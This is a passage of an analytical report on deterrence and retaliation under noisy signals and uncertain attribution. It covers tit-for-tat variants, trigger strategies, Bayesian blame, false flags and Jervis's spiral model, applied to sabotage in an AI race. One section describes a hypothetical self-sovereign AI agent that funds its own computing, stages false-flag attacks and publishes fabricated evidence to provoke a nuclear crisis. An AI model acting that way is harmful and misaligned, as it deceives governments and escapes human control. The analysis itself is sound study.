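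Recent events cannot settle such a dispute, because once attacks have alternated for long enough, the last ten look the same whoever began. Boerlijst and colleagues note that no finite memory of moves can replace the record of standing. In their simulations, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over 79 of 100 populations that began with permanent attackers when T was 5.5. This result calls for caution because the only errors in those runs were errors of execution, which contrition handles best.

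### Strategies that ignore who started it

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not depend on who was to blame, so it recovers from a false alarm just as it does from an accident. After B's mistaken reply, both sides attack for one period and then both refrain. This works because both sides can see that they attacked each other in that period, even if they disagree about everything before it.

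But Pavlov cooperates with a persistent attacker every second period, so the attacker averages 3 and Pavlov averages 0.5. Boerlijst and colleagues find Pavlov stable only if T + *w*P < R + *w*R. The payoffs used here don't meet that condition, so Pavlov also fails to deter attacks.

They also propose a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which returns to restraint only after two periods of mutual attack. This punishment is enough to deter attacks when *w* + *w*² is greater than 1, which requires *w* above about 0.62. Prudent Pavlov recovers from both accidents and false alarms, but with more fighting each time. The table counts the attacks that follow one error, assuming generous tit-for-tat forgives 20% of attacks.

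| Strategy | Attacks after an accident, including it | Attacks after a false alarm | Permanent attacker's average | Deters when *w* is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no end | no end | 1 | 0.67 or more |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 5 on average | 4 on average | 1.8 | 0.83 or more |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | no end | 1 | 0.67 or more |
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 3 | never |
| Prudent Pavlov | 5 | 5 | 2.3 | above 0.62 |

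Prudent Pavlov looks like the best of these if false alarms are common. But it requires both governments to attack each other on purpose for two periods and then stop together. If one loses count, the other will see a new attack.

Herrera and Kydd propose a different strategy, which they name after their paper's title. It punishes an attack, but treats the matter as closed if a period in which it gained at the other side's expense is followed by one in which it lost. After a false alarm, B attacks once, A replies once, and both then refrain. In a tournament with a 10% chance of each kind of error, where peace scored 5 and mutual attack scored 2, the strategy averaged 3.89 against itself. Contrite tit-for-tat averaged 2.17 against itself, barely better than constant fighting.

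The payoffs in that tournament helped the new strategy. An attack on a peaceful opponent gained the attacker only 1 and lost the victim 4. With the payoffs used in this report, a rival that attacked every second period would average 3.25 against the new strategy, more than the rival would get from peace. Generous tit-for-tat was also at a disadvantage because it forgave only 5% of attacks, while Molander's formula gives a limit of 75% for the tournament's payoffs.

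Herrera and Kydd use relations between the United States and China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a real case. Washington condemned the crushing of a peaceful movement and imposed sanctions. Chinese leaders described the movement as a Western plot to overthrow them. In 1994 President Clinton stopped tying China's trade status to its human rights record, though neither government had conceded anything. So cooperation can resume without the two sides agreeing on what happened. But the United States also had commercial reasons to do what the strategy prescribes, and the trade dispute lasted five years, which is long for a punishment that is supposed to be short.

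### Punishing bad luck that everyone can see

After a false alarm, the two sides no longer agree on who is in good standing, because each relies on its own observations, a condition game theorists call private monitoring. Under public monitoring, both sides see the same signal, which may still be wrong.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the classic model of public monitoring, in which several firms form a cartel and agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

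In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but the firms still punish one another with a price war when weak demand pushes the price below the trigger. If they agreed to overlook low prices because everyone was innocent, each firm could overproduce without risk and would start doing so. Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. The price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so a price war starts about once a year.

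The same reasoning applies to sabotage. Suppose both governments see one alarm, which sounds with probability α in a peaceful period and β if somebody attacks. After an alarm they attack each other for *k* periods and then return to peace. Write *V* for what a state expects to earn from a peaceful period onwards, and *L* for what it expects from the start of a punishment. Restraint holds if

$$T-R \le w(\beta-\alpha)(V-L), \qquad V-L=\frac{(1-w^k)(R-P)}{1-w+w\alpha(1-w^k)}$$

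This is the inequality for deterrence by punishment again, where β − α is how much an attack raises the chance of punishment. At *w* = 0.9 and α = 5%, the punishment has to last two periods if the alarm detects 80% of attacks, and eight if it detects 30%. The two states then spend about 9% of a long rivalry fighting in the first case and 29% in the second, all of it over false alarms. If the alarm detects fewer than about 21% of attacks, no punishment is long enough to deter them.

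Parties using a trigger rule must agree on whether the trigger condition was met, but not on who erred. George Downs and David Rocke applied these rules to arms control, with estimates of a rival's arsenal in place of the price. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, had already listed imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. But Green and Porter's firms must all observe the same variable to start and stop punishing together, and intelligence estimates are usually secret. An inspectors' report that both governments receive could replace the price, but a classified damage assessment could not.

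### When each side sees only its own signals

Private alarms undermine the trigger rule because they give each government a reason to ignore its own alarm. Suppose both governments intend to follow the rule and neither cheats. When B's alarm sounds, B can infer that it is false and that A, which has probably seen nothing, expects peace. Attacking would start a fight that A regards as unprovoked, so in a long rivalry B would rather ignore the alarm. But if B ignores its alarms, A can attack without fear of punishment. A public alarm doesn't create this problem, because B knows that A is about to attack.

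In a belief-free equilibrium, neither side needs to guess what the other has seen, because each chooses its mixture of attack and restraint so that the other earns the same from either move, whatever has happened before. Boerlijst and colleagues construct a simpler, related strategy for players who observe each other's moves correctly. With the payoffs used here, it lets a state hold any rival's long-run average payoff at exactly 3. The state always refrains after its rival refrains. After the rival attacks, the state refrains with probability 1/3 if it had refrained itself, and 2/3 if both had attacked. Against a rival that attacks in every period, the state refrains half the time, so the rival earns an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as it would have earned from peace.

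If signals are private but accurate enough, states can adjust the probabilities to allow for error, and some cooperation survives. But this cooperation depends on indifference, since Boerlijst and colleagues observe that two players who use such strategies have no reason to change but lose nothing if they do. A small extra motive to attack, such as an election or an ambitious general, would be enough to make a state abandon the strategy.

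### What would make contrition work

The two records have to match again, and sometimes one government can correct the mismatch alone. Suppose B attacks after a false alarm, then finds the faulty processor before A's reply arrives. B can record itself as the offender and accept the reply without retaliating, and the exchange ends after two attacks. Engineers at ByteDance sometimes spent days or weeks on faults of this kind, so a government that waits a month before replying will catch more of its own errors than one that replies overnight.

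If the two sides don't already agree on who erred, they need a shared investigation whose findings both accept. Such findings can end an exchange even if they are wrong. If an inquiry wrongly blames A and A accepts the verdict, B hits once, A holds back and peace returns. The feud continues if B rejects a correct verdict that clears A. Accuracy still matters for deterrence, because each wrong verdict exposes a state that had kept the peace to punishment.

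In a long rivalry, one unanswered blow hurts an innocent state less than a feud. But if A always accepted blame without an inquiry to avoid a feud, B could invent an attack, gain 2 by "retaliating", and do the same again next month. An investigation must therefore be able to reject false grievances as well as identify attackers.

Verbal apologies do not change the payoffs. By apologising, A can tell B that it knows what its own side did and will not retaliate for B's next attack, which helps when B cannot tell whether A's leaders are informed. But if attackers only had to apologise, a state could attack and apologise every month. For deterrence to hold, the attacker must lose at least 2/*w*, or about 2.2 at *w* = 0.9.

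Compensation can supply that loss without another attack. FAO notes that one justified reply does not fully compensate the victim, and with the payoffs used here B loses 3 and recovers only 2. If A paid B 3 in the next period, the payment would deter as well as the reply does and compensate B in full, apart from the chance that the game ends first. It would also avoid an attack that somebody might misread. But A would have to admit to the operation and probably explain how its software got into B's cluster. An intelligence service that wants to keep its access may prefer to stay silent and accept the reply, if it can persuade its own government not to retaliate.

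## Theory: deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Contrite tit-for-tat fails when two governments keep different records of who attacked. A victim of covert sabotage may have only a few suspects and some evidence, and it must decide how sure to be of the attacker's identity before it retaliates.

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move that judgement. Suppose the forensic evidence would point to the rival 90% of the time if the rival is guilty and 20% of the time if somebody else is. If the victim thought beforehand that the rival was as likely as not to be responsible, the probability of guilt becomes

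$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}\approx 82\%$$

If the victim's prior, its initial estimate of the chance that the rival was guilty, had been only 20%, the same evidence would raise it to just 53%. The evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.5 in both cases, but the starting odds differ. A victim that wants to be 75% sure before hitting back will therefore do so only if its prior was at least 40%. Better forensics can improve the evidence's 90% and 20% rates, but the prior depends on what the victim believes about the other possible attackers.

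### One defender, several suspects

Baliga and colleagues built their model around that dependence. It has one defender and any number of potential attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack, and that state decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may be "business as usual" or may point more or less strongly to one of the potential attackers, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

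The attacker gains *x* from an attack, and the defender loses *K*. The defender recovers *y* if it hits the culprit, where *y* may stand for stopping an attack in progress, gaining a reputation or satisfying an angry public. If it hits an innocent state, it gets *y* − 1, which is a loss. Any state the defender hits loses 1, guilty or not. Each government knows its own *x* or *y*, while the others know only how likely each value is.

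If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, hitting it is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates when

$$\beta > 1-y$$

With *y* = 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. An attacker goes ahead when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of being hit. This matches the earlier condition for deterrence by punishment, *g* < (*p* − *q*)*c*, with the cost of punishment set at 1. Since *y* is never negative, the defender is always willing to hit a known culprit, so its threat is credible and the only remaining problem is attribution.

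Suppose the rival and a third state have each been responsible for half of all attacks, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Evidence against the rival leaves the defender 82% sure that the rival did it, so the defender retaliates. Expecting this, the rival attacks only when the opportunity is most tempting. Then the third state becomes more aggressive and comes to account for 80% of attacks. The same evidence now leaves the defender only 53% sure that the rival did it, so it does nothing. The rival can see this and attacks more often. Its extra attacks bring some suspicion back onto it, which limits the increase, but they also make the third state a little less suspect than it would otherwise have been.

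So a rise in one state's aggression makes all the others bolder, even though they have no quarrel or agreement with one another. A defender that watched only its most aggressive enemy would make things worse, because the quieter states could then attack without risk.

This mutual encouragement is limited because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every suspect doubled its attacks, each would be as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues use this to prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium. In models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, which encourages further crime, so the same town can settle at either a high or a low crime rate.

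### When better intelligence weakens deterrence

In the model, some improvements in a defender's intelligence reduce the number of attacks it suffers, but others do not.

| Change in the defender's intelligence | Attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | fall | Every alarm becomes stronger evidence |
| Detects more attacks whose author is clear | fall | More of the guilty pay, and no innocent state does |
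| Detects more attacks of all kinds, identifies them as well as before | fall | Real attacks make up more of the alarms |
| Stops detecting attacks that it could never trace well enough to punish | fall | They no longer muddy the evidence against others |
| Detects more attacks that look like another state's | may rise | The evidence against that other state gets weaker |
| Learns to recognise conclusive proof, which is often missing | may rise | Evidence without the proof now looks weak |

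Baliga and colleagues illustrate the fifth row with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all of the Israeli ones and half of the Saudi ones look Israeli, and the rest look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israel's, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after either.

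Then Iran starts to detect all the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops answering such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. As a result, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%, and Iran stops answering those too. Israel then also attacks whenever it can, and Iran no longer deters either country.

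The result in the last row can occur with a single attacker. In the example, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms that point to North Korean servers. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, though they find it in a quarter of attacks. When an alarm comes without the snippet, they suspect it is false, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet. The United States now retaliates after one third of such alarms, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities.

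In the response-ratio model, better detection made exchanges grow because the government replied in the same way to everything it detected. A state with standing orders to retaliate faces that danger. Here the government judges each case separately, and better detection can make it stop replying, which is the danger for a state that consults its lawyers after each incident. Better detection can embolden or deter attackers only if they know roughly what the defender can detect.

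### Committing in advance

A defender that decides whether to retaliate only after an attack weighs the risk of hitting an innocent state against the benefit of hitting the culprit. It has no reason to consider deterrence, because the attack has already happened. A defender that can commit beforehand, through a published doctrine or standing orders, can also take deterrence into account. Baliga and colleagues prove that with such a commitment no attacker attacks more often than without it, and that the defender retaliates at least as often after some kinds of evidence, though it may do best to retaliate less often after others.

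In their example, a single attacker gets an opportunity in half of all periods. A strong signal appears after half of attacks and in a sixth of peaceful periods. A weak signal appears a third of the time whether anybody has attacked or not, so it carries no information. Without commitment, the attacker uses every opportunity and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. It responds to the worthless one because attacks are so common that guilt is an even bet anyway. With commitment, the defender promises to retaliate three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Attacks fall from half of all periods to a quarter. (The paper gives one quarter as the chance that the attacker uses an opportunity, but its payoffs imply one half, which is a quarter of all periods.)

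*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) advises policymakers to retaliate harder than they would like when it is clear who attacked, and to hold back more than they would like when it is not. It also recommends aiming threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive, since a state that would attack whatever the punishment is a poor target for a threat.

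Forgiving when the evidence is weakest spares more innocent states than forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does, but it also gives saboteurs a reason to spend money on making their attacks harder to trace. The main model excludes this possibility by fixing how traceable each attacker is. The defender could retaliate against some ambiguous attacks so that saboteurs can't rely on ambiguity, but it would then hit more innocent states.

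### Claiming to be strong

A state can also try to deter attacks by advertising what it could do in reply. It can test a missile, but a cyber weapon usually relies on an unnoticed flaw, which the target can repair once the weapon is shown. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, therefore study what a defender can achieve with words alone. Their defender knows whether it is strong or weak and sends a message that nobody can verify. Sending the message does not itself lower the defender's payoff. One attacker hears the message and decides whether to attack. The defender then gets fallible evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate.

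Messages cannot be wholly truthful in equilibrium. If the attacker believed them, a weak defender would gain by claiming strength, or in some cases a strong one by pretending to be weak. Equilibrium messages can be partly truthful, with a strong defender always claiming strength and a weak one sometimes bluffing. The working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), includes a case in which such messages reduce the overall chance of attack from 77.2% to 71.5%.

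With the paper's formulas and numbers, the attacker attacks 87% of the time after the defender claims strength, but only 41% of the time after it admits weakness. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence, so the attacker gains no safety by holding back. If the defender has admitted weakness, it retaliates only when it has evidence of an attack, so holding back makes retaliation less likely. Deterrence improves here because some messages come with a promise not to retaliate without such evidence.

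In a second case, messages raise the chance of attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender is slightly better off, with an expected loss of 0.249 instead of 0.260. It retaliates less often against an opponent that did not attack, because the opponent attacks more often, and the extra attacks come mostly when the defender is strong. This result is hard to apply to an AI race. A strong defender in the example recovers 90% of its loss by retaliating, but a laboratory that has lost three months of training does not get them back when its government damages someone else's cluster. Both cases also assume very poor evidence, with signs of an attack in 45% or 50% of peaceful periods. The model also has several equilibria, and nothing shows that two governments would reach the one with informative messages.

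More generally, no equilibrium deters every attack when attribution is imperfect, because a defender that expected no attacks would ignore its alarms, as it would with private alarms under the trigger rule.

### Whether to blame anybody

Even a victim that knows the culprit may say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a "blame game", in which blame can be a public accusation or a counterattack. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may or may not know which.

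Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one costs an uninformed victim *C*, since it looks weak or invites another blow, and doing nothing costs it *n*, for example in public anger. If *v* is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blaming is worth *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* and silence is worth −*n*. The victim should blame when

$$v > \frac{C-n}{g+C}$$

Suppose *g* is 2, *C* is 6 and *n* is 2. The victim then needs to be more than 50% sure that blame will hurt. If the attack leaks to the press and *n* rises to 4, that threshold falls to 25%. Public anger can thus push a government into retaliating on a weaker case, even though the evidence about who attacked hasn't changed.

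The formula explains some puzzling cases in which a victim does not accuse its attacker. Syria, for example, did not accuse Israel after Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. In Edwards and colleagues' interpretation, Syria knew who was responsible but could not retaliate in a way that would hurt Israel, and making an accusation without retaliating would have embarrassed Syria.

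Edwards and colleagues are also more pessimistic about forensics than Baliga and colleagues. In their game, an attacker will attack however good the victim's evidence is if blame cannot hurt it, or if it expects to gain more from the attack than it would lose from blame. To deter such an attacker, the victim has to reduce the attacker's gain or find a reply that hurts. But Edwards and colleagues also argue that unequal ability to attribute attacks is dangerous. A state that cannot tell who is attacking it, or whether a reply would work, is an easy victim and may decide to strike first because it has little to lose. This is a plausible but informal extension, since the game does not include a first strike by the victim.

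### False flags and catalytic war

In a false-flag attack, the attacker imitates another state. In the earlier example, the evidence points to the rival 90% of the time if the rival is guilty and 20% of the time if not. If a third party can copy the rival's tools well enough to raise the 20% to 60%, the same evidence raises a 50% prior that the rival is guilty only to 60%, and a 20% prior only to 27%. A potential imitator can therefore shield the rival even when inactive, because the defender knows that imitation is possible.

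Baliga and colleagues add one such imitator to their model. Other things being equal, it prefers to copy states that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against them and doesn't suspect the imitator. A state with a recognisable style and a bad reputation therefore attracts impostors, as North Korea did when Russian hackers used its internet addresses. Such a state can also blame impostors for its own attacks.

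Unlike that imitator, who only wants to avoid punishment, the third party in a catalytic war wants the other two to fight. Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962) is an early treatment from the Cold War. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) defines a catalytic war as one between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately starts or makes worse. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally hoping to draw in its patron, or a terrorist group.

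Baliga and colleagues assume that no attacker cares whether the defender hits somebody else, which rules out attacks meant to provoke retaliation against another party. Without that assumption, a false-flag attack can be worthwhile. Suppose a state in third place in an AI race would gain 5 if the two leaders began sabotaging each other, and a false-flag attack has a 30% chance of setting them off. Even if the attack does no useful damage, its expected benefit to the third-place state is 1.5. With a punishment of 10 and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected punishment is only 1. The defender's readiness to retaliate deters its rival but also gives the third-place state a reason to attack.

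Panda argues that the third party could soon be a "self-sovereign" AI agent, which earns enough to pay for its own computing and keeps running without human help. Suppose two nuclear powers compete to regulate frontier AI, and their measures threaten the data centres on which such an agent depends. The agent might find a crisis between them useful and attack one in the other's name. Without needing access to any nuclear system, it might also pose as an independent analyst of missile programmes, build up a record of accuracy, and then, during a crisis, publish false evidence that one side had moved its warheads.

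This argument concerns what is possible, and it requires an agent that can support itself, has a goal that a crisis would serve, and judges that a crisis would not destroy the power supply and chips it runs on. Panda's list also includes a case that requires much less. In a crisis, a government might detect an agent in its networks and wrongly believe that an adversary controls it. The agent need not want a conflict or know that one is possible. It might only be looking for computing time. This ordinary misattribution looks more likely than a deliberate plot. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that after AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security firm that investigated could not determine which model the attackers had used.

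Agents without a state behind them also change the prior, because the more intrusions they cause, the less any one intrusion suggests that a government was responsible. That should make governments slower to retaliate against an innocent rival, but by the logic of Baliga and colleagues, it also gives every real saboteur another suspect to hide behind. Threatening the agents themselves is mostly pointless when nobody can locate them.

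### One period, known odds and no second reply

All three models cover a single attack and a single response. Baliga and colleagues note that theirs also describes a continuing rivalry, but only if states ignore the past and treat each opportunity as new. That assumption excludes tit-for-tat and every other strategy that depends on past actions. The models represent future consequences as fixed numbers, such as the reputation included in *y* or the later retaliation included in Edwards and colleagues' *C*. But the harm from later retaliation depends on whether the exchange dies out, which these models cannot determine.

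They also assume that everyone knows the odds. Nobody has a large sample of sabotaged training runs with confirmed culprits, so the 20% in the Bayes example would in practice be an analyst's guess. If the true figure is 40%, the probability that the rival is guilty falls from 82% to 69%, and a government that requires 75% confidence before retaliating will have retaliated when it should have waited. An innocent state may also doubt that anyone could honestly have reached 82%.

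The most serious omission for the study of spirals is that a wrongly punished state never retaliates in the formal model. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* opens with an imagined case in which it does. Iranian hackers steal American fighter plans through a server in China, and the United States blames China and paralyses its military networks for a week. China believes the accusation is a pretext and causes blackouts around Washington in which several people die. An American missile then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. The formal model covers events only up to the paralysis of the networks, and the mistake enters it as a loss of 1.

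If the defender loses *z* instead of 1 by hitting an innocent state, it retaliates only when β is above 1 − *y*/*z*. With *y* = 0.25, doubling the loss raises the required certainty from 75% to 87.5%, and the 82% in the first example is no longer enough. A prudent defender would then retaliate less, and attackers who understood this would attack more. The omission also casts doubt on another of Baliga and colleagues' results, that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal never weakens deterrence, because such a weapon would also make a mistake harder to contain.

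Mistaken retaliation can also spread. In the earlier example with a response ratio of 0.9, the state detected 80% of attacks, blamed the right rival for 90% of those and replied with 1.25 times the force. The other 10% of its replies hit states that had not attacked it. If those states respond in the same way, each unit of attack leads to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 unit of new attack, and fighting across the group no longer fades. Better attribution would change which states are hit but would not reduce the total amount of fighting.

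Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could act as a "firewall" against a wider conflict, because a wrongly punished state may not know who hit it and so may do nothing. This could work when the retaliation is covert. But a government that retaliates in order to deter has to let the target know who hit it and why. The innocent state then knows whom to hit back, and if it too replies with 1.25 times the force, the exchange grows.

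## Theory: Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

A victim may know who acted against it but not why. A rival that doubles its cyber forces, or retaliates for an attack that never happened, may be planning aggression or may be frightened, and a response that suits one motive can be disastrous with the other. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two models of how governments misjudge such motives.

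### Opposite advice

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rival wants** | Mostly security | More than it has demanded so far |
| **The government's error** | It threatens or punishes, expecting better behaviour | It makes concessions, expecting better behaviour |
| **The rival's reaction** | It takes fright or offence and becomes more aggressive | It concludes that threats work and demands more |
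| **What happens next** | The government decides it was too mild and punishes harder | The government finally stands firm, but the rival thinks it is bluffing |
| **Advice** | Conciliate | Stand firm |

In both models, misperception leads to war. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* notes, the spiral model requires only one false belief, that punishment will work, while the deterrence model requires two. The government first wrongly expects concessions to satisfy the rival, and the rival then wrongly expects the government to keep conceding.

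Jervis thought that the adversary's intentions determine which model applies, so neither is right in general. Suppose that threatening a state that only wants security does 3 units of harm, conciliating an aggressor does 9, and the right policy does none. Threats are then the better choice if the rival has more than a 25% chance of being an aggressor, so a government can reasonably prefer threats while thinking its rival is probably harmless. But a frightened state that arms in response to a threat looks much like an aggressor, so a government that acts on a 25% suspicion will probably become more suspicious whichever kind of rival it faces.

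A rival's intentions alone don't determine whether conciliation is safe. The MIT notes observe that some aggressors, such as Germany under Wilhelm II, don't see themselves as aggressors, and conciliation may be safer with them. Conceding to a legitimate claim also reveals less weakness than conceding to an illegitimate one. A concession is more dangerous if it adds to the rival's power, because the rival may then want things it could not have taken before.

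### The security dilemma

The spiral model relies on the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives as one example Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open but could use the same navy to raid any coast and cut off any colony. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey overlooked Germany's colonies and trade, which were vulnerable to the British fleet.

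A state that only wants security prefers mutual restraint to attacking a peaceful rival, so the prisoner's dilemma does not describe it. Jervis instead uses the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. The table gives one state's payoffs in the form used in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024), with numbers chosen for illustration.

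| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 1 | −2 |
| **State attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Each state wants to do whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a probability μ that the rival is an aggressor who will attack regardless. Even if every other kind of rival refrains, restraint is worth (1 − μ) − 2μ and attack is worth 0.5(1 − μ), so restraint is the better choice only if μ is at most 20%. With *e* for the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival and *v* for the loss from being attacked while at peace, the limit is

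$$\mu \le \frac{1-e}{1-e+v}$$

Both sides have to be below the threshold. If everybody knows that A is harmless but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is an aggressor, A will attack out of fear, and B will attack because it expects A to.

Jervis identified two variables that make the dilemma better or worse. One is the offence–defence balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. When offence has the advantage, a surprise attack gains the attacker more and harms the victim more. If *e* rises to 0.8 and *v* to 4, the limit on suspicion falls from 20% to about 5%. The other variable is whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and other states can recognise an aggressor by the weapons it buys.

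| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous, since states can protect themselves only by threatening others | The dilemma remains, but each state gains more safety than it takes from others |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; purchases give some warning | Safest |

Software planted in a rival's data centre can serve for espionage or sabotage, which puts covert access of this kind in the top row.

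Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, dispute the usual view that each shift towards offence makes states worse off. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states' welfare is U-shaped in the offence-defence balance. Both do best under a strong defensive advantage, but they do worse at an intermediate balance than under a strong offensive advantage.

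### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had described arms races mathematically in the 1930s. Let *x* and *y* be the two states' levels of armament. In his model they change over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and runs away if *kl* is greater. If *x* rises by one unit and stays there, *y* eventually rises by *l*/*b*, which would in turn raise *x* by *kl*/*ab*. The ratio *kl*/*ab* has the same role as the product of the two response ratios in an exchange of attacks.

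Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1, and both states start with no arms. Then *ab* is 1, and *kl* is 0.81 when *k* = *l* = 0.9 and 1.21 when *k* = *l* = 1.1.

| Years | Each side's arms, reaction 0.9 | Each side's arms, reaction 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 536 |

In the unstable case, a small error can also determine whether the states disarm or race. Suppose the two states have some goodwill toward each other, so that *g* and *h* are both −1. With the reaction at 1.1, they disarm if their average level of arms is below 10 and race if it is above 10. Two states at 9 each are therefore disarming. If a false report leads one of them to add 3, the average rises to 10.5 and an arms race begins.

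Richardson saw his equations as describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in his model react to the quantity of arms, regardless of what the arms are for.

### What a build-up reveals

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) models two states, each either greedy or security-seeking. Each gathers private intelligence that leaves it trusting or fearful of the other, so neither knows how fearful the other is. The states decide whether to build weapons, see what the other has done, and may then attack.

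Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is greedy. A greedy state would build 90% of the time, and a security-seeking one would build only if frightened, which happens 40% of the time. If B builds, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is greedy to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4} = 36\%$$

If B does not build, the chance falls to 4%. A reasons correctly in both cases. If A now builds too, B can draw the same inference about A, and two states that only wanted security will each have more reason to fear the other. Kydd finds that build-ups can rationally cause fear, and that holding back can reassure. Weak states, and those that an arms race or a war would hurt badly, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

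Restraint reassures only if a greedy state would not imitate it. Suppose a security seeker loses *z* by leaving a weapon unbuilt, and a greedy state loses 2*z* because it had meant to use the weapon. Suppose also that the security seeker gains 4 from being trusted and the greedy state gains 6, because it could take advantage of the trust. A greedy state will imitate any concession with *z* below 3, and a security seeker will not make one with *z* above 4. Only concessions with *z* between 3 and 4 can separate the two types of state, which is why Kydd writes that the signal needs a middling degree of risk.

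In later work that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, Kydd lets the states play the Stag Hunt twice. A state that refrains from attacking in the first round risks a loss, but it learns whether its rival is an aggressor and can have peace with a harmless one in the second. With the payoffs above, the highest suspicion at which restraint is worthwhile rises from 20% to 43%. If the first round has only a tenth of the stakes, the limit rises to 84%. These results assume that aggressors attack at once. A patient aggressor would hold back in a low-stakes first round and attack in the second, so the first round would reveal little about the rival.

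### How small doubts spread

In Kydd's model, a few greedy states are not enough to make the others arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a few can be enough if the cost of arming varies continuously between governments and each knows only its own cost. A government that arms pays this cost and gains a small amount if the other side has not armed. A government that does not arm suffers a large loss *d* if the other side has armed.

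Suppose *d* is 10, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and the gain from arming alone is 0.08. Then 1% of governments have costs so low that they will arm whatever the other side does. The other 99% would prefer that neither side arm. But a government with a cost of 0.15 will not accept even a 1% risk of losing 10, so it arms as well, and the share that arms becomes 2.2%. Governments with slightly higher costs then arm because the risk is larger. The share is 32% after ten steps of this reasoning and 100% after fifteen. Both governments can reason this way before either has built anything, and in the only equilibrium both are certain to arm.

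Fear spreads through the whole range of governments if

$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every cost } c$$

where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. The condition fails if low costs are rare enough. If the 1% are still certain to arm but everyone else's cost is between 6 and 8, the process stops at once, because no one will pay 6 to avoid a 1% risk of losing 10. It also stops if one side's motives are common knowledge. So two governments can avoid this kind of race by learning roughly how reluctant the other is to arm, even if neither can rule out that the other is an aggressor.

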